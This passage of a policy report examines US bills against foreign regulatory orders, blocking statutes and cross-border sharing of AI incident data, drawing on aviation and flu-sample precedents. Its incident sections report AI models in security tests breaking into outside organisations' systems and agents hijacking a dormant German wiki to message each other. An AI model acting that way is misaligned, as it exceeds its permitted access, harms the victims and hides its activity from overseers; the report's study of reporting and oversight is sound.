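Allied governments object mainly to depending on decisions they cannot predict. In June the European Commission called security a shared concern and warned that restrictions should not discriminate against partners. According to National Law Review, President Macron told a G7 lunch attended by President Trump that the ability to switch models off overnight would damage American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access. In October Narayan made much the same point about relying on someone else's technology, saying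 Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Rasser proposes a compromise in which Congress would create an American agency to review new models for up to 30 days before release, publish its findings and eventually recognise the evaluations of allied governments. This would keep the American head start but make it predictable. Whether the head start is reasonable depends mostly on its length. If AISI receives a model after the American review ends but before anyone can use it, AISI loses little except time to prepare. Approved American organisations had already had access to Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico reported the request, and AISI was still waiting.

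## American bills to reject orders from foreign regulators, 2025 to 2026

Export controls can keep a model from a foreign regulator, but they rarely cover test results or incident logs. Since July 2025, members of Congress have introduced several bills that might protect such records. Most propose non-recognition rules, which would stop American courts from enforcing certain foreign orders. One would ban compliance, as the older blocking statutes do. None is mainly about AI safety, and none has become law.

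| Bill | Foreign rules it targets | Who would have to obey it | What a company could win by suing | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4278 (July 2025) | Digital-market rules | American courts and agencies | No right to sue | In the House Judiciary Committee |
| H.R. 9385 (June 2026) | Sustainability rules | Companies as well as courts | In a 2025 Senate version, compensation and up to $1 million in punitive damages | Sent to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee |
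| GRANITE Act, H.R. 10174 (August 2026) | Laws restricting speech | American courts | A declaration that the order is unenforceable | In the House Judiciary Committee; Senate version introduced in September |
| HOMEFRONT Act, H.R. 10309 (September 2026) | Laws restricting speech | American courts and officials | A declaration, an injunction, $25,000 and legal fees | In the House Judiciary Committee |
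| Wyoming HB 70 (February 2026) | Laws restricting speech | Wyoming courts and officials | At least $1 million, and more if the threatened fine was larger | Passed the state House, stalled in the state Senate |

The federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. For an AI developer, their wording matters more than their titles. It would matter, for example, if the AI Office ordered an American company to hand over its internal evaluation results for a model sold in Europe or face a fine.

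### Digital-market rules and trade secrets

Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced H.R. 4278, the *Protect U.S. Companies from Foreign Regulatory Taxation Act* (2025). It would bar federal and state courts and agencies from recognising or enforcing a foreign judgment based on a "foreign digital market regulation". The bill names the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for large online platforms, but its definition also covers any foreign law that makes a company disclose information protected by American law, such as trade secrets or proprietary algorithms. Unpublished evaluation results could often qualify as trade secrets, so the definition probably covers the EU's AI Act too.

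The bill protects only companies "integral to the national interests of the United States". A company qualifies if it does business with the federal government, is organised under American law, must comply with a foreign digital-market rule and provides a "core platform service". The Digital Markets Act lists search engines, operating systems and cloud computing among these services, so Google and Microsoft would qualify more easily than a company that mainly sells access to a chatbot. The President could add any other company.

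The AI Office's order might not count as a "judgment", although a fine for refusing to comply would be closer to one. If the fine did count, an American court could not help the Commission collect it. The developer could still send the results to the Commission without breaking American law.

The bill would also let the President take any action in the public interest to protect a covered company from an "adverse action" by a foreign court or agency, which could include the order itself. The President might try to forbid the disclosure under this power, but that would be hard to justify as protection if it exposed the company to a European fine.

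The bill exempts foreign laws that are substantively similar to an Act of Congress. If Congress required developers to give evaluation results to an American regulator, the exemption could cover the AI Act's similar rules.

### A ban on following European sustainability rules

Fitzgerald introduced H.R. 9385, the *PROTECT USA Act of 2026*, to prohibit important American companies from complying with foreign sustainability due diligence rules. Its main target is an EU directive that requires large companies, including some based outside Europe, to look for and address environmental damage and human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains.

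The *PROTECT USA Act of 2025*, a Senate bill with the same stated purpose, would bar covered companies from complying with the foreign rules. They could still do whatever an American statute requires or whatever they lawfully do in the ordinary course of business. If the ban would cause a company particular hardship, it could ask the President for an exemption and would have to receive a written decision within 30 days.

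The Senate bill also forbids anyone from taking adverse action against the company over the foreign rules. Violators risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million and up to three years without federal contracts. The company can sue them for its losses, including anything it paid under the foreign rules (a clawback). But the bill makes no exception to foreign states' immunity, so the most likely defendants are private businesses, such as a German manufacturer that drops an American supplier for refusing to report on its mines.

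The penalties apply to people who take adverse action or break regulations issued under the Act, but not expressly to a company that violates the ban by complying with the foreign rules. Unless the government issued regulations covering such violations, a company would struggle to convince a European court that it faced serious punishment at home.

Many AI developers would probably count as covered companies. Hogan Lovells reads the Senate bill's definition as including any business that deals with the federal government. It is less clear that the AI Act is a sustainability rule. A foreign law meets the definition if it makes companies do all three of the following:

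- assess the environmental or social impacts of their operations or value chain
- act on those impacts
- report the impacts and what they did about them

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A lawyer could argue that these risks and incidents are social impacts, and that the bill therefore forbids the developer to obey the AI Office. A court would more likely conclude from the rest of the bill that Congress meant supply chains and the environment, so the bill would not block the order for evaluation results.

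H.R. 9385 may also have lost its ban. In *Support for ANS to H.R. 9385, the PROTECT USA Act*, the National Association of Manufacturers backs a substitute text and describes the bill as a shield against the enforcement of court judgments. If the substitute only blocks enforcement, it is another non-recognition rule. Manufacturers that sell in Europe have reason to prefer such a rule, because a ban would force them to choose between American and European penalties.

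The association's *NAM to House* reports that the bill went to the full committee after a subcommittee markup. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had earlier hoped that Europe would drop the requirements and "avoid the need for Congress to consider legislation", according to EIN Presswire's *Chairmen Guthrie, Hill, and Jordan Write to Oppose EU Crackdown*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, business groups were still complaining in November 2026 that the directive threatened American sovereignty.

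### The bills on foreign censorship

The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills grew out of a dispute between Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and 4chan, an American message board. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in 2025 under Britain's Online Safety Act, and later another £520,000. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded by drafting a model bill. Representative Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced the federal version, which Byrne (2026) explains in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*.

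The GRANITE Act would bar American courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a "foreign censorship law". An American who received such an order, even by email, could ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 normally gives foreign states immunity from such lawsuits, so the bill adds an exception.

A foreign law counts as censorship if it restricts or penalises expression, targets expression because of its content or speaker, or compels disclosures that would reasonably be expected to discourage expression. Recognising the law in an American court must also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Byrne argues that developing AI models is a form of expression and lists the AI Act among the foreign laws that reach too far into the United States.

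The bill would cover an order for evaluation results only if the order fit the clause on compelled disclosures. The developer would have a better argument if the AI Office asked how a model answered political questions than if it asked whether the model could break into a power company's network. American regulators also require companies to disclose technical information, so a court might find no conflict with the First Amendment. The bill therefore probably doesn't cover most safety evaluations. If it did, the developer could get a declaration but would remain free to comply.

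It is also unclear whether the federal bill would remove the European Commission's immunity. The bill refers to a "foreign state", which the EU is not, although a court might treat the Commission as an agency of the EU's member states. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) says that the Commission's immunity comes from a separate statute on international organisations, which the bill does not amend. But the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this statute gives such organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, so a new exception for foreign governments might also apply to the Commission.

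Representative Warren Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act goes further than GRANITE in most respects. It would stop American officials from helping to investigate or enforce foreign censorship laws, prevent extradition under those laws and create a public database of foreign censorship attempts. It would also set aside the entire 1976 immunity statute for these lawsuits. A company could challenge a fine in a foreign court without losing its right to resist enforcement in the United States.

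But as written, HOMEFRONT would probably not affect the developer in the example. It defines a foreign order to include demands and fines "issued by a foreign court", and Byrne warns in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* that this wording may not cover regulators such as the European Commission, so the bill might not apply to the AI Office. The bill's definition of censorship also mentions compelled disclosure of user information, which most evaluation results do not contain.

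Wyoming's HB 70 avoids one of these problems because it lets people sue international organisations as well as foreign states, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Byrne, who co-wrote the bill, says damages would be at least $1 million or the maximum fine threatened, whichever is greater. ITIF gives 10% of the defendant's US-related revenue instead of the maximum fine, but Byrne's account is more likely to be right. If the bill covered an AI Office order, a developer threatened with a €1 billion fine could in theory claim the same amount in Wyoming.

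That claim would probably fail, because a state cannot override federal immunity laws. Wyoming's House passed the bill 46 to 12, but it ran out of time in the Senate. Byrne reports that a version planned for 2027 keeps the non-recognition rule but drops the right to sue. New Hampshire has a similar bill.

A narrower federal bill, the *Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act of 2025*, passed the Senate in April 2026. Despite its title, it could protect AI developers that obey an American export control. According to congress.wiki's summary, the House version would bar private parties from using American courts to collect foreign judgments that punish compliance with US sanctions or export controls. If a German customer lost access to a model because of another directive like the one of June 2026 and won damages in Germany, it could not collect them in California. The bill would not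 help a developer that had no export control to justify withholding evaluation results.

### Ofcom's 197 notices and companies with customers abroad

Supporters of the censorship bills often cite Ofcom's requests for information. According to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), Ofcom confirmed in April 2026 that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses, and "almost all of the targets quietly complied". Byrne counts four public refusals, all by Byrne's clients.

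The notices are a useful comparison because, like the AI Office's order, they demand information. But Ofcom's figure counts only the notices it sent, so it doesn't show how many were answered. A company that silently ignored a notice would not appear among the public refusals, and some companies may have received several. Many recipients probably had British customers or offices and would have answered even if a GRANITE Act had been in force.

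The bills would change the law only slightly for a company with no presence abroad. American courts already generally decline to enforce foreign penalties, and Byrne describes the non-recognition rule as confirming what judges have decided. The rule's main benefit is certainty, which could encourage a small company to refuse foreign orders. Ofcom has trouble collecting fines from such companies. According to *America Has 46 Days to Draw the Line Against Foreign Censorship* (Ji, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it would not recover every fine.

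A leading AI developer is in a different position, because the Commission can act against its European assets and sales without an American court. The Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act*, which supports such bills, says that they cannot protect companies that keep a foreign presence. A company could close its European offices and keep serving Europeans online until governments blocked it, but few banks or hospitals would want to depend on a model they might lose that way. A developer that stayed could not raise the foreign compulsion defence in a European court either, because American law would not forbid it to hand over the results.

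### Retaliation, treaties and opportunistic lawsuits

Supporters argue that foreign regulators can email threatening demands at almost no cost, while the companies that receive them have to hire lawyers or give in. Byrne wants the risk of an American lawsuit to push regulators back to formal requests between governments. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* cites the SPEECH Act of 2010, which Congress passed unanimously and which stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fail First Amendment standards. The Cato Institute considers these bills less harmful than imposing tariffs or penalizing companies that comply with foreign censorship.

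Formal requests make more sense for criminal investigations than for AI supervision. The AI Office would usually have no treaty to rely on, so telling it to use official channels could amount to a refusal.

Other governments could retaliate by letting people sue American officials in their courts. The Cato Institute replies that lawsuits over online speech would only highlight how much freer speech is in the United States. That answer is weaker when the dispute is about access to technology. For example, a European government could remove the US Commerce Department's immunity and let local companies sue over the loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026. ITIF also urges caution about making foreign officials personally liable, because American officials should not face that threat for doing routine duties either.

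HOMEFRONT could also put the United States in breach of its treaties. Its ban on extradition applies despite any treaty obligation, and Byrne suggests adding similar language to the ban on helping foreign investigators. American courts would follow the new statute, but the other country could still treat a refusal as a breach and stop answering American requests. H.R. 4278, by contrast, directs the President to consider existing international commitments before acting.

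The objection about opportunistic lawsuits applies mainly to the damages in Wyoming's HB 70. R Street compares them with those under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which led to many lawsuits because people could claim money without proving harm. Under HB 70, a company could likewise claim the full amount of a fine it had never paid. GRANITE avoids this by offering only a declaration, although a regulator might ignore one. The Cato Institute would also award legal fees, as the SPEECH Act does. Byrne would prefer large damages but expects Congress to accept a declaration more easily.

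## How refusal affects cooperation after an AI incident

Most of the American bills would leave a developer free to answer a foreign regulator. That freedom matters most after an accident, when victims and authorities need information quickly and the developer may be the only one who has it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. No blocking law seems to have affected what the two companies told anyone afterwards, so the incidents show how well developers share information when no government forbids it.

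### Who learned of the July 2026 incidents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the first break-in itself. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack by the time the two security teams made contact. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published a letter to OpenAI in which two members of Congress cite a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week.

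OpenAI then contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, according to Fortune (2026), and gave Hugging Face's security staff special access to its models. OpenAI also found that its models had used accounts on four other online services, and said it was notifying the owners directly. Hugging Face's customers and outside experts had to wait longer for answers. In late July KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the attack had exposed customer data. Fortune reported on 24 July that outside experts wanted to know how the models had justified their behaviour, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

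Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, identified three break-ins the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, these victims might not have learned of the break-ins for months.

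Governments got their information in several ways. Both companies privately told the European Commission before their public announcements. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relayed OpenAI's public updates in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, ten days after its announcement. The AI Office sent its first binding questions in late August. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so the July announcements had covered only a small part of the problem.

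### Reporting deadlines and their gaps

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Mayer Brown (2025) describes California's deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares them with New York's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

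| Rule | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
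| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The European deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. California's runs from the discovery of the incident, and New York's from the developer's determination that one has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report later, and the victim may find the attack first, as Hugging Face did.

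None of the July incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside it. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

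The EU code fits the case better because it covers cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. But the duty behind it applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. OpenAI could not make that argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if it was already selling that model in Europe. No public record shows whether the companies' private messages to the Commission counted as formal reports.

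OpenAI did formally report a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters had established that its leadership had known for weeks. The Commission has refused to say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its reporting duty.

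The reports differ in content as much as in their deadlines. A New York report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. A first report under the EU code must also describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the cause, including what the model produced and which instructions it received.

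The code conflicts directly with foreign blocking laws. It lets a developer redact a report only as far as other EU law requires, so an American or Chinese secrecy rule would not justify withholding information. A developer subject to such a rule would have to break either its commitment under the code or its home country's law.

A report to one government does not automatically reach another. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and shares them with state legislators and the governor, though it may remove trade secrets first, according to CalMatters (2025). Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators once the two sides have agreed how to protect it. The AI Office could then tell American officials about an American company's accident even if no American law required the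 company to report it.

### Four stages of a cross-border response

No treaty organises the international response to an AI incident. The July cases suggest four stages, which can overlap. The times in the table are estimates of when the information would still be useful.

| Stage | What must cross a border | How soon | Legal barriers that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Which systems the model reached, whether the attack continues, and whom to contact | Hours | China's rule on unpublished software flaws |
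| Logs and identifiers | Times, internet addresses, account names and lists of copied data | One or two days | Data protection law; export controls on working attack code; Article 36 of China's Data Security Law if an authority asks |
| Cause analysis | The model's instructions, outputs and settings, and the record of who was monitoring it | Weeks | Article 36; China's Decree 835; the French law of 1968; a direction under Britain's 1980 Act |
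| Repeat tests | Access to the same version of the model under the same conditions | Weeks, before the developer alters or deletes it | American export controls; China's proposed licences for large models |

The first warning after an incident faces the fewest barriers, because most blocking statutes restrict what people give to foreign authorities, and those who need the warning first are usually private companies. Article 36, for example, would not stop a Chinese developer from telling a German company that an AI agent was inside its servers.

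A 2021 Chinese regulation could be more of a problem, because it forbids people who discover software flaws to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. If an escaped model had exploited such a flaw, the model's Chinese developer could warn the maker but might have to withhold the details from the company under attack. European law could help once the maker knew, because the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products since 11 September 2026 to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw, according to Taylor Wessing. The warning goes to a national response team and ENISA.

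Logs and identifiers matter most to victims who have not noticed the incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached could hardly have started an investigation without this information. Data protection law applies if the logs contain personal data, but a developer can usually remove names that the victim does not need. It could also remove attack code if export controls covered it.

Blocking laws are most likely to interfere with the cause analysis, because it consists of internal technical records that regulators want. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first disclosure left open, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Only the developer can answer most of these.

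Repeating a test requires the model itself. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. This makes another accident less likely, but outsiders cannot repeat the test unless OpenAI reactivates the model. OpenAI brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the models involved.

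An export order like the American one of June 2026 would exclude foreign evaluators from such tests. Even an informal request could exclude them, as AISI found when it lost early access to new models. American evaluators could still run the tests and send most of the results abroad, but a foreign regulator would have to trust their methods or persuade them to run tests it chose.

### Delay, silence and retaliation

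A blocking law could make cooperation worse in three ways, of which delay has the best evidence. China left most American requests for bank records unanswered, and the disputes over OVH's customer data and Chinese audit papers each lasted years. All three cases concerned old records that someone could preserve, so the investigators lost time but not necessarily the evidence. Delay could do more harm during a live attack, when the victim may lose more data every hour.

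Even an approval procedure that works well may be too slow. China's blocking rules and the EU's Data Act give officials about a month to respond, which is longer than any of the deadlines for a first report, and Article 36 has no time limit.

A blocking law might also lead companies to withhold more than it requires. A lawyer who is unsure whether a warning counts as a disclosure to a foreign authority will probably advise waiting. The risk grows with the number of governments that want information, and OpenAI says it is working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to PYMNTS. No AI company has publicly blamed a blocking law for its silence. The July cases show why such silence could matter, since one voluntary disclosure led Anthropic to find three more victims. But they don't show how the companies would have behaved under a ban on disclosure.

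The evidence that one refusal leads to another is weaker. A government that receives nothing has less reason to answer the other government's next request, but it may look for another way to get the information, as American investigators did when they went directly to the Chinese banks. The CLOUD Act agreements show that governments bargain over reciprocity, but not that a refusal by one causes a refusal by the other. No government seems to have withheld AI incident data in retaliation so far.

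### Whether secrecy can increase sharing

Supporters of strict secrecy can argue that it produces better information. A developer that expects foreign plaintiffs to read its incident logs may write less in them or avoid looking for incidents at all. Its engineers could be more candid if its home law kept the logs out of foreign courts.

Aviation offers good evidence for part of this argument. When the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety problems in 1975, many did not trust an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reporting program the following year. It removes names from the reports and now receives around 100,000 a year. In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.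 Both schemes also reduced the fear of punishment, so confidentiality alone may not explain why people reported more.

Those schemes protect information after someone has shared it, whereas a blocking statute stops people from sharing it with a particular authority. The aviation evidence therefore supports limits on who may read an incident report and how they may use it, but gives little support to a ban on sending the report. A government worried about lawsuits could let a developer send its logs to a foreign regulator on the condition that the regulator keep them out of court.

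AI rules already contain some of this protection. A California statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state to restrict reports about internal use of models to staff who need them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has given an assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. They would also let a company send a short notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

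But secrecy can keep a warning from people who need it. Anthropic had good reason to withhold most of its transcripts, since it was protecting the organisations its models had attacked, but outside researchers could not use them to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. A regulator could read the full transcripts in confidence and publish the lessons, but only if the developer's government let the regulator see them.

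### How states divide an air accident investigation

Governments solved a similar problem for air accidents by agreeing in advance who leads an investigation and who may take part. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) first adopted these rules in 1951 as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The state where the accident happened normally leads. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, read the relevant documents and attend the analysis of the flight recorders. Manufacturers can take part as advisers. Any state must provide relevant information if the investigators ask for it.

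The investigators normally send the other states a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, so they do not assign blame. States must restrict other uses of cockpit recordings and witness statements unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

This system can spread a warning quickly, but a fast warning is of limited use if it leaves out the cause. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, Indonesia led the investigation with American help. Within nine days, American regulators had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor. But the order did not name the software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

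Annex 13 also eventually got the evidence examined in a much more hostile case, though it could not make the country responsible investigate itself convincingly. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran initially refused to give the recorders to the United States or Boeing. American sanctions were another obstacle, but the Treasury promised within days to waive them for the investigation. That July Iran sent the recorders to France, where foreign representatives attended the analysis. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, rejected Iran's final report as inadequate.

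An AI version of the system for investigating plane crashes would work less well because the victim's state would hold less of the evidence. The state where a plane crashes usually has the wreckage and the recorders, while the manufacturer's state has the design records, so each needs the other's help. After an AI attack, the victim's state may have only some server logs, while the developer has almost everything else. Letting the victim's state lead the investigation would achieve little unless the developer's government promised access beforehand. A single escaped model can also attack organisations in several countries at once, so those countries would have to agree on who leads.

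### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) shows that refusal can win better terms. For decades, countries had sent flu viruses to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which watched for dangerous changes and prepared viruses for vaccine makers. By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from the bird flu H5N1 than any other country. That year it stopped routinely sharing samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister objected that poor countries supplied the viruses for free and then could not afford the vaccines.

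Indonesia sent only a few samples over the following years, which made it harder for the laboratories to tell whether the virus was starting to spread more easily between people. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 strengthened Indonesia's complaint, because rich countries had already reserved much of the vaccine supply. In May 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It asks countries to share potentially pandemic viruses promptly and manufacturers that benefit from the network to help pay for it. Companies that receive the viruses sign contracts to provide benefits, such as setting aside a share of their vaccine production for the WHO.

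Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples therefore helped produce a fairer system for sharing. It was luck that the virus did not cause a pandemic while governments negotiated that system. If it had begun to spread between people in Indonesia, the missing samples could have delayed the warning and the vaccine, including for Indonesians.

Model weights resemble virus samples in that the recipient can copy them and the sender cannot take them back. But the closest parallel to Indonesia is a country whose companies have suffered an AI attack. It has server logs that the foreign developer needs in order to understand its own model, and it could withhold them until it gets access to the model or to defensive tools. Hugging Face received such tools from OpenAI without bargaining. A government that had to bargain might eventually get a good agreement, but Indonesia waited four years for one.

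## How a law against handing over weights or safety data could be written

Indonesia could bargain with flu samples because its own laboratories held them. Private developers hold model weights and safety data, and they may prefer to obey the foreign regulator, so a government that wanted to bargain with either would first need a law. That law would have to specify what it covers, whose demands it blocks, when the ban starts, who can lift it, how violations are punished and what the company may say about its refusal.

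### Which material and which authorities

The argument for a law that covers only weights is that nobody can recall a copy of them once it is handed over, while a description of a security flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the developer fixes the flaw. A narrow law would still let foreign regulators get the logs they need after an accident. American judges would also take it more seriously than a broad one.

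However, some safety data is itself dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what developers can share with outside evaluators into three levels of detail. At the lowest level, a developer lists its safeguards and the types of incident it tracks. At the highest, it shares transcripts of attempts to break the model, the hostile prompts it used to train refusals, and direct access to the filters that screen answers. This detailed material would be very useful to an attacker, whereas the lists would be almost no help.

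The law could cover model weights and a few kinds of safety data, such as working methods for bypassing safeguards and details of unfixed flaws, but exclude ordinary test scores and incident logs. A government that mainly wants bargaining power might prefer to cover all safety data, but it would then block many requests that it has no reason to oppose.

The definition of weights should include versions saved during training and anything someone could use to rebuild the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can read a model's internal calculations in full might recover parts of the model, or even its weights.

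A law that blocks every foreign authority protects the weights from rivals and from allies with poor security, but it also shuts out allied institutes whose tests the home government may find useful. Blocking only listed authorities avoids this, but naming a government is a public accusation, and an unlisted authority could pass the material to a listed one. The law could instead set conditions that any authority can meet, such as a secure facility, a promise not to share the material and equal access in return.

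The law could also distinguish between demands by their connection to the regulator's country. According to Sidley's *EU Blocking Statute* (2022), the European ban targets sanctions on business that has no link to the country imposing them. A similar test for AI would allow demands about models on sale in the regulator's country and block the rest. That seems fair, but it would block demands about unreleased models, which include some of the most dangerous and can cause accidents abroad during testing.

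Whichever authorities the law covers, it should apply only to disclosures to governments, not to disclosures to foreigners in general. Otherwise, a developer may have to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### An automatic ban or an order for each case

An automatic ban lets the developer tell the foreign regulator as soon as a request arrives that it is forbidden to comply, and it protects the weights even if officials are slow to act. But like the French law, it can also block harmless requests.

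An order against a particular demand is more convincing abroad because officials have examined that demand and decided that it matters. But the foreign deadline may pass before they decide. JD Supra's *China Publishes Blocking Statute* notes that China's 2021 rules set no time limit for the ministry's assessment. It is also not yet clear, according to CMS, whether a prohibition order under Decree 835 would have an end date, or how the ministry would change or withdraw one.

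An automatic ban makes most sense for copies of weights, because handing them over by mistake can't be undone. For safety data, officials could block disclosure with an order that identifies the foreign demand, lists the records covered and expires after 90 days unless they renew it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, quotes Anthropic's view that the power to block unsafe models should rest on a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", a standard that would also suit these orders.

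The order should also require the developer to preserve the records, so that the foreign regulator is delayed but the evidence is not lost. Lawmakers have tended to neglect preservation. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve and when to restart.

### Exemptions and deadlines

An exemption lets the developer comply when refusing would do more harm than disclosing. A trade ministry deciding on exemptions would understand what a refusal costs the company but might not understand the technical risk. A security agency would understand the risk but has little reason to approve one, because nobody will blame it for the developer's lost sales. An AI safety institute could probably judge the technical risk best, though it might find it awkward to refuse a foreign institute it works with. It would be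 sensible for the institute to advise and a minister to decide, since a refusal can start a diplomatic dispute.

Existing laws give officials a month or longer to decide what a company may send. The French office SISSE has one month to issue its opinion and specifies which categories of documents are allowed, according to Mondaq's *France Adopts a New Decree*. China's Decree 835 also allows approval within a specified scope but sets no deadline, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. Partial approval is worth copying because most requests mix harmless records with sensitive ones, but a month is too long to wait after an accident.

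An AI law could give officials ten working days to decide routine requests and 24 hours for requests about incidents. It should also specify what happens if they miss the deadline. For safety data, silence could count as approval, so that officials couldn't refuse a request by delaying. For a copy of the weights, silence should count as refusal, because an overworked office might otherwise accidentally allow a release that could never be undone.

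### Penalties and explanations

A small fixed fine would do little to deter a leading developer that faces a far larger one from the European Commission. A fine based on turnover would deter more, but it would punish the company for a conflict that two governments created. The threat of prison might persuade a foreign judge to take the law seriously, but it could also lead managers to move sensitive records abroad before any demand arrives. Limits on public contracts and trade, like those in Decree 835, work better against companies that depend on their home market than against the local subsidiary of a foreign developer.

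The law should let the developer explain its refusal, or the developer will lose much of the benefit of the foreign compulsion defence. DS Avocats (2022) explains that the official opinions in the French procedure are meant to give the blocking law more force before foreign courts. An unexplained refusal also looks suspicious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw conclusions against a company that denies them access without adequate justification, and a regulator would probably do the same.

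The argument for secrecy is that explaining a refusal might reveal a security flaw or what the home government knows about one. Officials could avoid this by issuing a standard certificate that identifies the law, the records it covers, an official to contact and the kinds of access still available, without giving the security reasons.

### What in-place inspection requires

If the law bans copies of weights, the foreign regulator needs another way to examine the model. The simplest is to send inspectors to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or use monitored devices that the company supplies. Charnock and colleagues add document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. Inspectors could also run many of the same tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

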